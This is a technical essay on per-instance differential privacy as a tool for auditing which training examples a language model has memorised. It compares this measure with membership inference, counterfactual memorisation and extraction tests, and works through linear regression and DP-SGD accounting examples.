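# Per-instance differential privacy as an audit of which training examples a language model has memorised

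## Privacy loss, memorisation and what a per-example audit would report

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the outcome of a computation. Statistical offices and technology companies use it when they publish averages, tables or trained models calculated from personal data. The limit is a worst-case one that holds for every possible dataset and record, so readers can learn little from it about any particular record. In *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, Wang (2017) used the same mathematics to measure how much one specific record affects the outcome, given the rest of the dataset.

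Large language models sometimes output their training text almost word for word. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints an exhibit in which GPT-4, prompted with part of a Times article on taxi medallions, continues with hundreds of words that match the original except in a few places. If an auditor had a number for each training text's effect on the model, they could read the texts with the largest effects first. It is not obvious that per-instance privacy loss can be that number, partly because researchers mean several different things by "memorised".

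### How a training example affects a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. A token is a word or part of a word. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result.

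Training sets the model's parameters by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program draws a random batch of examples and calculates a loss for each one, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. It then calculates the gradient of each loss, a list of slopes (one per parameter) showing which way to nudge each parameter to lower that loss. The program averages these gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. An example directly affects the model only through the gradients it contributes, but it also has an indirect effect, because each step changes the parameters at which all later gradients are calculated.

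A training example may contain only part of a document, or several documents. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a long work may be spread over many examples. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Google language model, describes packing documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so that several short documents could share one sequence and a long document ran across several. Any claim about adding or removing "one record" therefore has to specify the privacy unit, which is whether a record means a token sequence, a document, or everything that one person wrote. A guarantee for one sequence gives much weaker protection to the author of a novel that fills a hundred sequences.

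### Differential privacy as a limit on guessing

Training involves chance. The parameters start at random values, the batches are random, and some training methods add random noise on purpose. The same algorithm run twice on the same data gives two different models, so an algorithm and a dataset together define a probability distribution over models. Write D for a dataset, D′ for the same dataset with one record added or removed, and A for the training algorithm. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

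Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any property of the trained model, for instance "it completes this phone number correctly". With ε = 0.1, and leaving δ aside, one record can make no outcome more than about 11% likelier. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. (Some authors swap a record for another one instead of removing it. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so their values of ε are not directly comparable.)

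The plain ε guarantee may fail with a small probability δ. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, recommend keeping δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records. At δ = 1/n, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0.

A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the scale of ε. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and give the answer assigned to that result. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says it one time in four. The ratio is 3, so ε = log 3, or about 1.1. Cyffers (2025) gives this calculation in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, and also shows that the same ε can give much less accurate results when there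 are more possible answers. With 3,790 emoji to choose from, a mechanism with ε = log 3 returns a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Returning the right one three times in four requires an ε of about 9.33.

For a trained model, differential privacy is most usefully read as a limit on how well an observer who receives the model can guess whether a certain email was in the training data. Saying yes when the email was absent is a false positive, and saying no when it was present is a false negative. As *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains, the observer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other; someone who allows almost no false positives can trust every yes, while someone who insists on identifying every email that was in the training data may raise many false alarms. Under differential privacy, as *That which we call private* (2019) states, the true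 positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ.

So at ε = 2, an observer who wrongly flags 1% of absent records can correctly flag at most about 7% of the records present. At ε = 10 and the same false-alarm rate, the calculated ceiling is far above 100%, so it doesn't limit the observer. But if the observer wrongly flags only one absent record in a million, the ceiling at ε = 10 is about 2%. A large ε is a weak guarantee, but it still limits how many records an observer can identify with high confidence.

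Wang describes the observer as someone who knows everything in the universe except whether the target record is in the dataset. Whatever the observer then does with the model, including prompting it, fine-tuning it or inspecting its parameters, cannot raise ε unless it uses the training data again. This property is known as robustness to post-processing. Privacy losses from repeated uses of the same data also add up to a total that can be calculated, and private training of neural networks depends on this.

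### Fixing the dataset and the record

The inequality above has to hold for all datasets and all records. Wang's step was to drop both requirements. Take the actual training set D and one record i in it, and write D₋ᵢ for the same set without that record. The per-instance privacy loss ε_i is the smallest ε for which

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ

holds for every S, and also holds with D and D₋ᵢ exchanged, at a stated δ. The largest such value over every conceivable dataset and record gives back the ordinary worst-case ε.

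| | Dataset | Record | What ε depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (worst case) | any | any | the algorithm |
| Personalised differential privacy | any | fixed | the algorithm and the record |
| Per-instance differential privacy | fixed | fixed | the algorithm, the record and the dataset |

The gap between the top and bottom rows can be very large. Wang gives the example of an algorithm with a worst-case ε of 10 whose privacy loss on a particular well-behaved dataset is only 0.1. There is no gap when the computation is a simple count, because each person changes the result by one regardless of who else is in the data. In machine learning, a record's effect depends heavily on the other records in the dataset.

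A worst-case guarantee has to cover even hypothetical records that are not in the dataset. In another of Wang's examples, a census bureau publishes the average household income of a township, with some noise. If the richest person on earth lived there, the average would rise by far more than the noise could hide, so a reader can infer that this person lives elsewhere. That inference breaks the formal guarantee, though Wang doubts that the billionaire would mind. The case for ignoring such hypothetical records is even stronger in an audit of training data, because the auditor only wants to know about texts in the dataset.

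The middle row of the table serves a different purpose. Liu, Wang and Smola (2015), in *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization*, used personalised privacy to give each user of a recommender system a separate level of protection. In the current formulation of Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, every person has a budget that the algorithm must respect whatever that person's data are. When the task is to publish an average, the algorithm can comply by giving less weight to people with strict budgets, or by leaving them out. These budgets are guarantees set in advance, and they have to be set independently of the data. Cyffers and Ziani prove that if a record's budget could change with its contents, everyone would be back within a factor of two of the strictest budget. A per-instance loss is instead calculated afterwards from the data,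 and the algorithm need not be differentially private.

Training needs to be random for the definition to be useful. If training were fully deterministic and removing one record changed a single parameter in its last decimal place, the two possible models would be distinguishable with certainty, and ε_i would be infinite despite the trivial difference. This makes the definition hard to apply to ordinary language models, whose training has some randomness, but none designed to obscure the contribution of a single text.

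### DP-SGD: training with designed randomness

Abadi and colleagues supplied what is still the standard way to put the randomness in. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, changes ordinary gradient descent at each step of training:

1. **Sample.** Put each training example into the batch independently, with some small probability.
2. **Clip.** Calculate every example's gradient separately. If its length exceeds a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C.
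3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. **Update.** Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average.

Clipping caps how much one example can contribute to a step, and noise proportional to that cap makes it hard to tell whether the example contributed at all. Sampling also helps, because an observer does not know which steps used the example. Accounting then uses the number of steps, the sampling rate and σ to calculate an upper bound on the total privacy loss.

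The bound on privacy loss depends on the method used to calculate it as well as on the training. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' method of accounting gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run. An ε from accounting is an upper bound, and the true loss may be well below it.

Worst-case accounting is also likely to overstate the privacy loss for single records, because it treats every example as if its gradient reached the cap C at every step. An example that the model already predicts well may have a much shorter gradient, in which case it changes the noisy average less than the worst case allows.

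Privacy of this kind greatly reduces accuracy. Cyffers cites 39.2% accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark for fully private training at ε = 8, compared with around 90% for the best model trained without privacy.

### Membership inference, counterfactual memorisation and extraction

Researchers who study memorisation in language models mostly do not calculate ε. They run tests on models, and the tests measure different things.

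Membership inference puts the observer's guessing game into practice by trying to decide from a model whether a given record was in its training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the strong version, which needs reference models. The attacker trains these in the same way as the target but on different subsets of the data, so that any given record is in some subsets and missing from others, and then compares scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that an email has a loss of about 2.0 under the reference models trained on it and about 2.6 under the others. If its loss under the target model is 2.1, the attacker guesses that the target was trained on it.

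Empirical audits use successful membership inference attacks to put a lower bound on the privacy loss. If an attack classifies a record as a training example in 30% of the models trained with it and 1% of those trained without it, then e^(ε_i) must be at least 30 (ignoring δ), so ε_i is at least 3.4. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because a better attack may exist.

Counterfactual memorisation drops the guessing and asks how much better models predict a text when they have trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as a difference between two averages:

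mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x for which the model's top guess is right. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. A recipe for pork and vegetable soup with wonton noodles scored 0.58, which means that training on the recipe raised accuracy on it by 58 percentage points. Two notices about new stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, scored about 0.04, because models that had seen similar notices could predict either one nearly as well without training on it. The contrast between the recipe and the notices does not depend on the number of passes through the data, but the high scores probably overstate the effect in large models, since these small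 ones made 60 passes and present-day training usually makes far fewer.

Counterfactual memorisation is closely related to the per-instance loss ε_i and easy to confuse with it. It averages over many random training sets and measures only accuracy on x, whereas ε_i keeps the rest of the dataset fixed and covers every property the model could have.

Extracting a training text means getting the model to output it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if the model, given "My phone number is" and always picking the most likely next token, produces "555-6789". Developers now run a standardised version of this test on their own training data. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's team took a large sample of training texts, gave the model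 50 tokens of each, and compared its output with the next 50 tokens of the text. They counted a complete match as exact memorisation and a match within an edit distance of 10% as approximate memorisation.

If an attacker has tuned the prompt in such a test until the wanted text comes out, the text may come from the prompt rather than the model. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the New York Times, if one measures it at exactly the right point. This objection has little force against the 50-token test, because the prompt is the preceding text and contains none of the words under test.

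A harder problem is that a model can complete a text without needing to have memorised it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the prompt "The murder was committed by" and the continuation "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but the placeholder name is so common that a model might produce it anyway. They tested whether such continuations were also likely after unrelated openings. For the largest Llama and OPT models they tried, between 55% and 90% of the sequences classed as memorised under the usual criterion looked merely common. These percentages are rough, because the test is a shortcut that they validated against counterfactual memorisation on only 50 sequences, with a correlation of 0.71. Even at 55%, an extraction test alone would be a poor guide to which particular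 record a model depends on.

Extraction tests can also miss memorised text. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "memorisation" for what someone could reconstruct from the model by any means, so a text may be memorised even if a particular prompt fails to extract it. Membership tests don't fill this gap. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could infer an example's membership and whether they could extract it. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that a text can have high counterfactual memorisation and still resist extraction, and that a model can reproduce a text in full even when every loss-based score shows no sign of memorisation. They constructed their examples to show that these measures can disagree, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

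### The list an auditor would want

The ideal audit would list every training record with its ε_i, at a stated δ and a stated privacy unit. Wang calls this the "pDP of a data set" and describes calculating each record's privacy loss relative to all the others, then looking at the whole distribution, including the extreme tail. An auditor would want to learn from the list whether the model reproduces each record, and whether the record identifiably influences the model, meaning that someone with the model could tell whether the record had been in the training data.

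People who demand the erasure of their data under European privacy law need a way to verify that it is gone, and rights holders want to know whether a model reproduces their works. Developers also want a list of memorised examples because, as Che and colleagues note, deployment policies increasingly require them to quantify memorisation.

By definition, ε_i concerns a record's influence on the model. It relates to reproduction only through how much including that record changes the chance that the model reproduces its text, and this change can be tiny when the data contain many copies of the text.

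None of these people could simply have the list, either. Wang warns that per-instance losses themselves contain private information about the entire dataset, and says the data holder should keep them confidential, even from the people who contributed the data. For example, a medical letter might have a surprisingly low loss because the dataset contains another letter much like it, and publishing the number would hint at the other patient. A developer would have to run the audit internally, or a trusted inspector would have to read it on site.

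Per-instance privacy loss is also hard to compute for a language model. The definition compares two distributions of models, one from training with the record and one from training without it, but a developer usually has a single model, which is one draw from the first distribution. Retraining many times for each record is infeasible at the scale of a commercial language model. In linear regression with a suitable kind of noise, though, both distributions have known formulas, so one can calculate every record's loss directly.

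## Linear regression: where each record's loss can be calculated

The simplest regression fits a single number, the average. Suppose a company publishes the average of 100 numbers after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.05. If the first 99 numbers average 0, a hundredth number of 0.1 moves the average to 0.001, while a hundredth number of 5 moves it to 0.05.

Suppose an observer knows the other 99 numbers and wants to know whether the hundredth is in the data. The observer must decide which of two bell curves of the same width the published figure came from. One is centred on 0 and the other on the average with the extra record. The best strategy is to answer yes when the figure lies past the midpoint between the two centres. With a record of 5, this gives a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%, so the observer's advantage (the difference between the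 two rates) is 38%. With a record of 0.1, the rates are 50.4% and 49.6%, and the advantage is about 0.8%.

Only the ratio of the shift to the noise matters here. Call it r. The best advantage is 2Φ(r/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The per-instance loss ε_i is the ε that solves

Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r) = δ.

| Hundredth record | Other 99 records | Shift | r | Best advantage | ε_i at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
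|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | average 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| 5 | average 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 38% | 4.4 |
| 5 | all −5 | 0.1 | 2 | 68% | 10 |

If every number has to lie between −5 and 5, the bottom row shows the largest possible loss in a dataset of this size, so the worst-case guarantee is ε = 10. The person whose number is 0.1 gets the same guarantee, although their actual loss is 0.06. A person whose number is 5 would have a loss of zero if the other 99 numbers were also 5.

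There is also a shortcut, which Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, state in per-instance form: ε_i is at most r · √(2 log(1.25/δ)). At δ = 10⁻⁵ that is about 4.8 times r. It is convenient because it makes the loss proportional to the shift, but it is only safe for small losses. At r = 2 it gives 9.7, which is already below the true value. (The corresponding formulas in Wang's paper need more care. For noise with covariance A⁻¹/γ, Lemma 4 multiplies the shift by γ where it should use √γ, equation 3 leaves γ out, and both lack a factor of √2.)

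### Leave-one-out error and leverage

Wang defines a record's per-instance sensitivity as the distance between a computation's results with and without that record, before any noise is added. For an average of n numbers, this is the record's distance from the average of the others, divided by n. The sensitivity therefore depends on how badly the other records predict this one and how much weight this one carries in the fit. The same two factors appear in regression, where the weight differs from record to record.

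Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up. Write θ for the coefficients that minimise the total squared error over all the records, θ₋ᵢ for the coefficients fitted without record i, and X for the table with one row of features per record. Then

θ − θ₋ᵢ = (y_i − x_iᵀθ₋ᵢ) · (XᵀX)⁻¹x_i.

The first factor is the leave-one-out error, which is the error in predicting record i with a model fitted without it. The second depends only on the features and is large when x_i is unusual compared with the rest of the table. Statisticians measure how unusual x_i is by its leverage, h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i, which lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the records add up to the number of coefficients.

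Suppose a dataset of 100 property sales contains 99 flats of 100 m² and one estate of 1,000 m², and an analyst fits a single coefficient, the price per square metre. The estate has a leverage of 0.50 and each flat has 0.005. If the estate sold for €100,000 more than a fit to the flats alone predicts, its leave-one-out error is €100,000, and removing it changes the fitted price by €50 per square metre. Removing a flat with the same leave-one-out error changes the fitted price by only €5 per square metre. If the estate had sold for exactly the predicted amount, removing it would not change the fitted price, however large the estate.

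Training errors can be a misleading guide to which records are influential. A record's training error is (1 − h_i) times its leave-one-out error, so the fitted model misses the estate's price by about €50,000 and the flat's by about €99,500. The estate has ten times the flat's influence, but its training error is about half as large because including it moves the fit towards its price.

A record's exposure depends on its leverage and error even when nobody adds noise. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) analyses an attacker who sees only the model's loss on the target record. The analysis holds the target fixed and draws all the other records at random from a Gaussian model, so the randomness comes from the data. Including the target in training multiplies its squared error by (1 − h_i)², which for small leverages is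 a drop of about 2h_i times the squared leave-one-out error. The paper proves that in large samples the power of the best attack depends on the target only through its leverage and its error, both measured against the population the data come from. This is good evidence that the importance of these two quantities is not just a by-product of adding Gaussian noise, but it doesn't give a value of ε_i, because the result averages over datasets and an audit has only one.

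### The list depends on the noise

When the regression has several coefficients, ε_i depends on the shift in each direction relative to the noise in that direction, so the length of the shift alone does not determine it. Wang compares several ways of choosing the noise.

An analyst can add equal noise to every coefficient, which is simple but adds more than most records need. The noise can instead follow the fit's statistical uncertainty, with covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻¹. This makes the shift-to-noise ratio proportional to the leave-one-out error times the square root of the leverage. Wang also describes a "democratic" choice, with covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻². The leverage then cancels out, and among records whose feature vectors have the same length, the ratio depends only on the leave-one-out error.

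So two auditors could calculate ε_i correctly for the same regression on the same data and still rank the records differently, because one release used equal noise and the other "democratic" noise. The ranking depends on the noise as well as the dataset. This is not a problem when the auditor is examining a model that was released with a particular kind of noise, but it matters a good deal when the auditor has to assume one.

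Noise whose shape depends on the data also leaks information, because removing a record changes that shape. Wang derives a bound on ε_i for a method that publishes one random draw from the posterior distribution (the range of coefficients that remain plausible given the data). The bound contains terms that depend only on the record's leverage, so it stays above zero even for a record that the model predicts perfectly.

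### Other smooth losses

Nothing so far required more than matrix algebra, because squared error is an unusually simple loss. Wang also proves a general version. Let ∇ℓ_i(θ) be the gradient of record i's loss at the fitted parameters. Then

θ₋ᵢ − θ = H⁻¹∇ℓ_i(θ).

At the end of training, the gradients of all the records (and of any penalty term) sum to zero. Removing record i moves the parameters until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient can move the parameters a long way.

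H is an average of the Hessian along the straight line from θ to θ₋ᵢ. For squared error, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the formula can be used directly. For any other loss, calculating the average requires knowing θ₋ᵢ, which is what the formula is meant to find. The usual approach is to use the Hessian at θ instead, assuming that it changes little along the line.

That approximation is closely related to the influence function, an older statistical tool for estimating the effect of removing a record without refitting. Dorseuil and colleagues compare the two. A single Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) on the loss without record i gives the exact answer for linear regression. An influence function leaves record i in the Hessian, so in linear regression its estimate is only 1 − h_i times the correct value. The difference is tiny for a flat in the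 property example, but for the estate the influence function gives €25 per square metre instead of €50. The error is therefore largest for the kind of record an auditor is looking for. Researchers also apply influence functions to language models, with further approximations.

Several things have to be true before the formula yields a privacy loss:

- Training must end at a stationary point, where the total gradient is zero. A model whose training stopped early has not reached one.
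- The loss must be smooth. Wang's conditions cover neural networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, but exclude the lasso (a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) and networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero.
- The Hessian must be invertible. It is not if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the loss, as in ordinary regression with more coefficients than records. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, repairs this.
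- Someone must have added noise of a known size and shape, because without it any shift at all makes ε_i infinite.

Even when a neural network is smooth, its loss usually has many stationary points, and training without record i may end up at a different one. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) points out that for such losses, the dataset alone doesn't determine each record's privacy loss.

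### How far below the worst case the losses fall

Wang measured the gap on data simulated from a linear model with Gaussian errors. Every record's features had length 1, and the outcomes lay between −1 and 1. The algorithm released ridge regression coefficients with Gaussian noise of σ = 4, and δ was 10⁻⁶. For people in the dataset, protection was more than ten times stronger than the worst-case guarantee. For anyone, including hypothetical people whose records are the hardest to protect, it was six times stronger. Fixing the dataset therefore accounts for a factor of six, and the rest comes from looking only at people in it.

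These factors are specific to a favourable case. The simulated data came from the kind of model that regression assumes, so the leave-one-out errors were well behaved. The worst case is extreme. For the related method of posterior sampling, Wang constructs it by aligning the outcomes with a direction in which the features barely vary, which makes the coefficients enormous, and then choosing a target record that points the same way. Wang finds it unreasonable that a statistician who has spent two years collecting a dataset should have to add noise to guard against such a construction. That seems right to me as an objection to the amount of noise, but it is little help in predicting how large the gap will be on messy data.

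The worst-case ε sometimes gives no information. In *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, Redberg and Wang (2021) fitted a private linear regression to a public dataset on wine quality. They put no limit on the size of the coefficients, so no finite worst-case ε existed, but they could still calculate a finite loss for each record.

Wang warns against finding the largest ε_i in the dataset and then adding just enough noise to bring it down to some target. The amount of noise would then depend on the private data, which makes it a different algorithm with different losses. Asiaee and colleagues use a safer method to generate synthetic data. They spend part of the privacy budget on a noisy score of how unusual each record is, and then give unusual records less weight, which shrinks their shifts. In simulations with planted outliers, this substantially reduced the success of membership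 inference against those outliers. On three real datasets, the benefit varied.

### Who may see the list

A single ε_i can reveal information about the other records, which is why Wang wants data holders to treat it as a "confidential certificate". In the example of averaging 100 numbers, suppose the company tells the owner of the record 5 that her loss is 4.4 (to enough decimal places). She looks up the ratio that gives this loss, finds r = 1, and concludes that her record moved the average by 0.05. The other 99 numbers must then average either 0 or 10. If nobody's number can exceed 5, they average 0, and she has learned exactly what the company added noise to hide. She could also have made up her record in order to learn its loss. Wang calls this the danger of "malicious dummy users" and leaves it as an open problem.

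Redberg and Wang give an example in which the attacker isn't in the dataset. They use the ex-post loss, a variant of the loss that also depends on the published output o. It is the absolute value of log(Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o]), where D′ is the dataset D with the person added or removed. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of patients with some diagnosis. The true count is 37 and the published one is 40.3. An outsider knows that she is not in the data and that adding her would raise the count by one. If the hospital tells her what her ex-post loss is, she can solve for the true count and gets two answers, 37 and 42.6. The count must be a whole number, so she learns that it is 37.

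Their solution is to publish a function instead of a list. Each person puts in their own data and gets back an upper bound on their own ex-post loss. For this Redberg and Wang use objective perturbation, a method that adds a random linear term to the loss before minimising it, so that the fitted parameters come out random. For linear and logistic regression, the exact ex-post loss depends on the private dataset in only two places:

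1. The person's leverage. The penalty on large coefficients puts a ceiling on this, whatever the other records are.
2. The product of the person's gradient with the gradient of the whole objective (without the random term) at the released parameters. That second gradient is just the random term with its sign reversed, so its likely size is known from σ.

Substituting these two limits leaves a formula that needs only the released model and the person's own data. Anyone can evaluate it as often as they like, even in collusion with others, without additional privacy loss. The bound holds with high probability, and the publisher can choose that probability.

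However, the function no longer measures how unusual a person is in this particular dataset. It replaces their actual leverage with the largest possible value, and the other records affect the result only through the released model. This is acceptable for telling people how exposed they might be, but an auditor who wanted to know whether a record stands out from the others would lose half of the information.

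Redberg and Wang also offer a more accurate "privacy report", which uses part of the privacy budget to publish noisy versions of the two missing quantities. In the basic version of the report, the bound can still be up to 12 times the true loss, plus an additive error. They compared the two methods on credit card data from 30,000 clients with a total budget of ε = 1. In the setting they highlight, the report used 0.8 of the budget, leaving 0.2 for the model. The report estimated each client's loss from the model more closely, but this advantage disappeared once they counted the losses caused by the report itself. For linear and logistic regression, they recommend the bound that uses no extra budget unless someone needs the extra accuracy. Both methods require a convex, twice-differentiable loss function, so they do not apply to neural networks.

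Yu and colleagues prove that, for neural networks trained with DP-SGD, the developer can tell each owner their own ε_i without increasing anybody else's privacy loss. The apparent conflict with Wang's result comes from different definitions of the loss. Wang fixes the dataset, so each person's loss depends directly on the other people's records. Yu and colleagues instead fix the sequence of models produced during training and let the other records be anything, so their ε_i depends on those records only through that sequence, which already contains noise.

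The theorem requires that the calculation use only the sequence of models and the owner's own record, and that only the rightful owner receive the result. The formal proof also requires the output to include the sequence of models along with ε_i, so that no two sequences can give the same output. The protection the theorem preserves for everyone else applies to the training run that actually took place, not to every run that could have happened.

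Computing the number exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires the unrounded length of the owner's gradient at every training step. If that length is updated less often, the owner receives an estimate. A more serious limitation is that the theorem relies on noise added during training. If a developer trained a model in the ordinary way, no added noise protects the sequence of models, and the theorem doesn't justify telling anyone their number.

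It is easier for a developer to show the public only how the losses are distributed. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues published the average and several quantiles of ε_i, which added a privacy loss of ε = 0.1. The published average was 0.681 (the true value was 0.686), and the published 90th percentile was 1.647 (the true value was 1.682). This is accurate enough for comparing groups or models. But 6,000 of the dataset's 60,000 images lie above the 90th percentile, the highest quantile published, and these include the records an auditor would most like to see.

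Values also go out of date once people can act on them. Yu and colleagues warn that people with large losses may be more likely to ask for deletion, and that deletions can worsen the privacy of those who remain. In the property sales, removing the estate doubles each flat's leverage from 0.005 to 0.01, so a flat with a leave-one-out error of €100,000 moves the fitted price by €10 per square metre instead of €5.

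## Image classifiers trained with noise: adding up each example's loss

Neural networks have no formula like the one for linear regression, because training takes thousands of steps, each starting from the random result of the one before. An auditor can still calculate one example's privacy loss at each step of DP-SGD and add up these losses over the whole run.

Researchers worked out how to add up each example's privacy loss between 2020 and 2023, and tested this on small image classifiers. They agree on the loss from a single training step, but not on how to treat the randomness of the intermediate models.

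### The cost of one step

Suppose an observer knows the current model and wants to work out from the next one whether a particular image is in the training data. If the image is absent, the next update is a known sum plus noise with standard deviation σ. If it is present, the batch includes it with probability p, and its clipped gradient then shifts the sum. The noise is the same in every direction, so the direction of the shift doesn't matter, and the privacy loss from this step depends only on p, σ and the length g of the clipped gradient.

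Write P for the distribution of the update with the image in the data, and Q for the distribution without it. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1),

where E_Q is an average over outcomes drawn from Q. Higher orders give more weight to the rare outcomes that would give the image away.

Order 2 is easy to work out by hand. Let L be the ratio of the shifted bell curve to the unshifted one, so that P/Q = 1 + p(L − 1). Under Q, this ratio L has an average of 1 and a variance of e^(g²/σ²) − 1. The average of (P/Q)² is then 1 plus p² times that variance, and the step costs

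ln(1 + p²(e^(g²/σ²) − 1)).

With p = 0.01 and σ = 1, a training step adds about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to an example's privacy loss if the example's gradient has length 1. If the gradient has length 0.1, the step adds about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 170 times less. For short gradients, the added loss is close to p²g²/σ², where g is the gradient's length, so it grows with the square of the length.

These privacy losses add up over the steps. Adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the total at order α converts it into an ε at a chosen δ. At order 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this term is 11.5, which is large enough to obscure the difference between the two gradients. Accounting programs therefore keep totals at many orders and use whichever gives the lowest ε. The table shows the result if a gradient stays the same length for 10,000 steps.

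| Gradient length | Order-2 total | ε from order 2 | ε from the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 13.2 | 7.5 (order 4) |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11.5 | 0.5 (order 49) |

### Following one training run

Worst-case accounting gives every example the top row, with g equal to the clipping bound C at every step. Yu and colleagues use measured gradient lengths instead. Their program does the following during training:

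1. At regular intervals, calculate every example's gradient at the current model and store its length, or C if it is longer than that.
2. At each step, calculate every example's Rényi cost from its stored length, p and σ.
3. Add the cost to that example's running total.
4. Carry out the DP-SGD step as usual.

After the last step, the program converts each example's total privacy loss into an ε_i. Every step adds to an example's total, even when the batch left that example out, because the observer doesn't know which steps used it. These calculations don't change the trained model or its worst-case guarantee.

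Training only calculates gradients for the examples in the batch, so the program saves work by reusing each example's stored gradient length for many steps. It also rounds the lengths to the nearest hundredth of C. The tightest bounds on the Rényi privacy loss have no simple formula, so the program calculates them numerically, once for each distinct length. For 200 passes over the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes, such as cats and ships), with the lengths updated once per pass, this takes about ten million calculations without rounding and 100 with it. Rounding reduced the time from about 26,000 seconds to under 3.

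Those timings exclude computing the gradients. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues updated the lengths three times per pass, and each update needs a gradient for every example in the dataset. The accounting therefore required about three times as many gradient calculations as the training did.

The shortcuts make the estimates only slightly less accurate. Yu and colleagues tracked 1,000 random examples exactly, at every step, and found that the results had a correlation above 0.99 with the estimates, even when the lengths were updated only once every two passes. A developer who wants exact figures can also clip each gradient to its own stored length, so that the example never contributes more than the program has accounted for. On CIFAR-10 this version was 74.0% accurate, compared with 74.1% for ordinary DP-SGD.

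### When a third of the images are at the maximum

On CIFAR-10, the worst-case ε was 7.8, and values for individual examples ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. For a classifier trained to predict gender on UTKFace, a set of about 15,000 face photographs, they ranged from 0.1 to 4.5. Most examples were better protected than the worst-case figure implies, which is expected because the method uses a measurement in place of an assumed maximum.

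The CIFAR-10 results are much less useful for the images with the highest losses, which matter more to an auditor. About 35% of the images, some 17,500, reached the maximum, and the 70th percentile was already 7.69. The list separates the safest images from one another very well, but it can't rank the third of the dataset that an auditor would want to look at first.

This is not a measurement error, because clipping limits an image whose gradient is fifty times the bound to the same influence on this model as one whose gradient is just over it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to learn, only about 3% of the images reached the maximum. Yu and colleagues suggest that on easy tasks the training loss falls quickly and the gradients shrink with it.

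The share of images at the maximum also depends heavily on where the developer sets the bound. Yu and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several bounds, expressed as multiples of the median gradient length at the start of training. Nearly 70% of the images reached the maximum when the bound was 0.1 times the median, compared with about 2% when it was 1.5 times the median. An auditor who flagged every image at the maximum would therefore flag about 35,000 images with the smaller bound and about 1,000 with the larger one, although developers choose the bound for accuracy, not for auditing.

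Raising the bound spreads out the top of the list, but the noise has to grow in proportion, which can harm the model. An easier option would be to keep the gradient lengths from before clipping, which the program already calculates. These would distinguish the extreme images from the merely difficult ones, but they would no longer rank images by privacy loss, because the clipped-off part of a gradient was never used to update the model.

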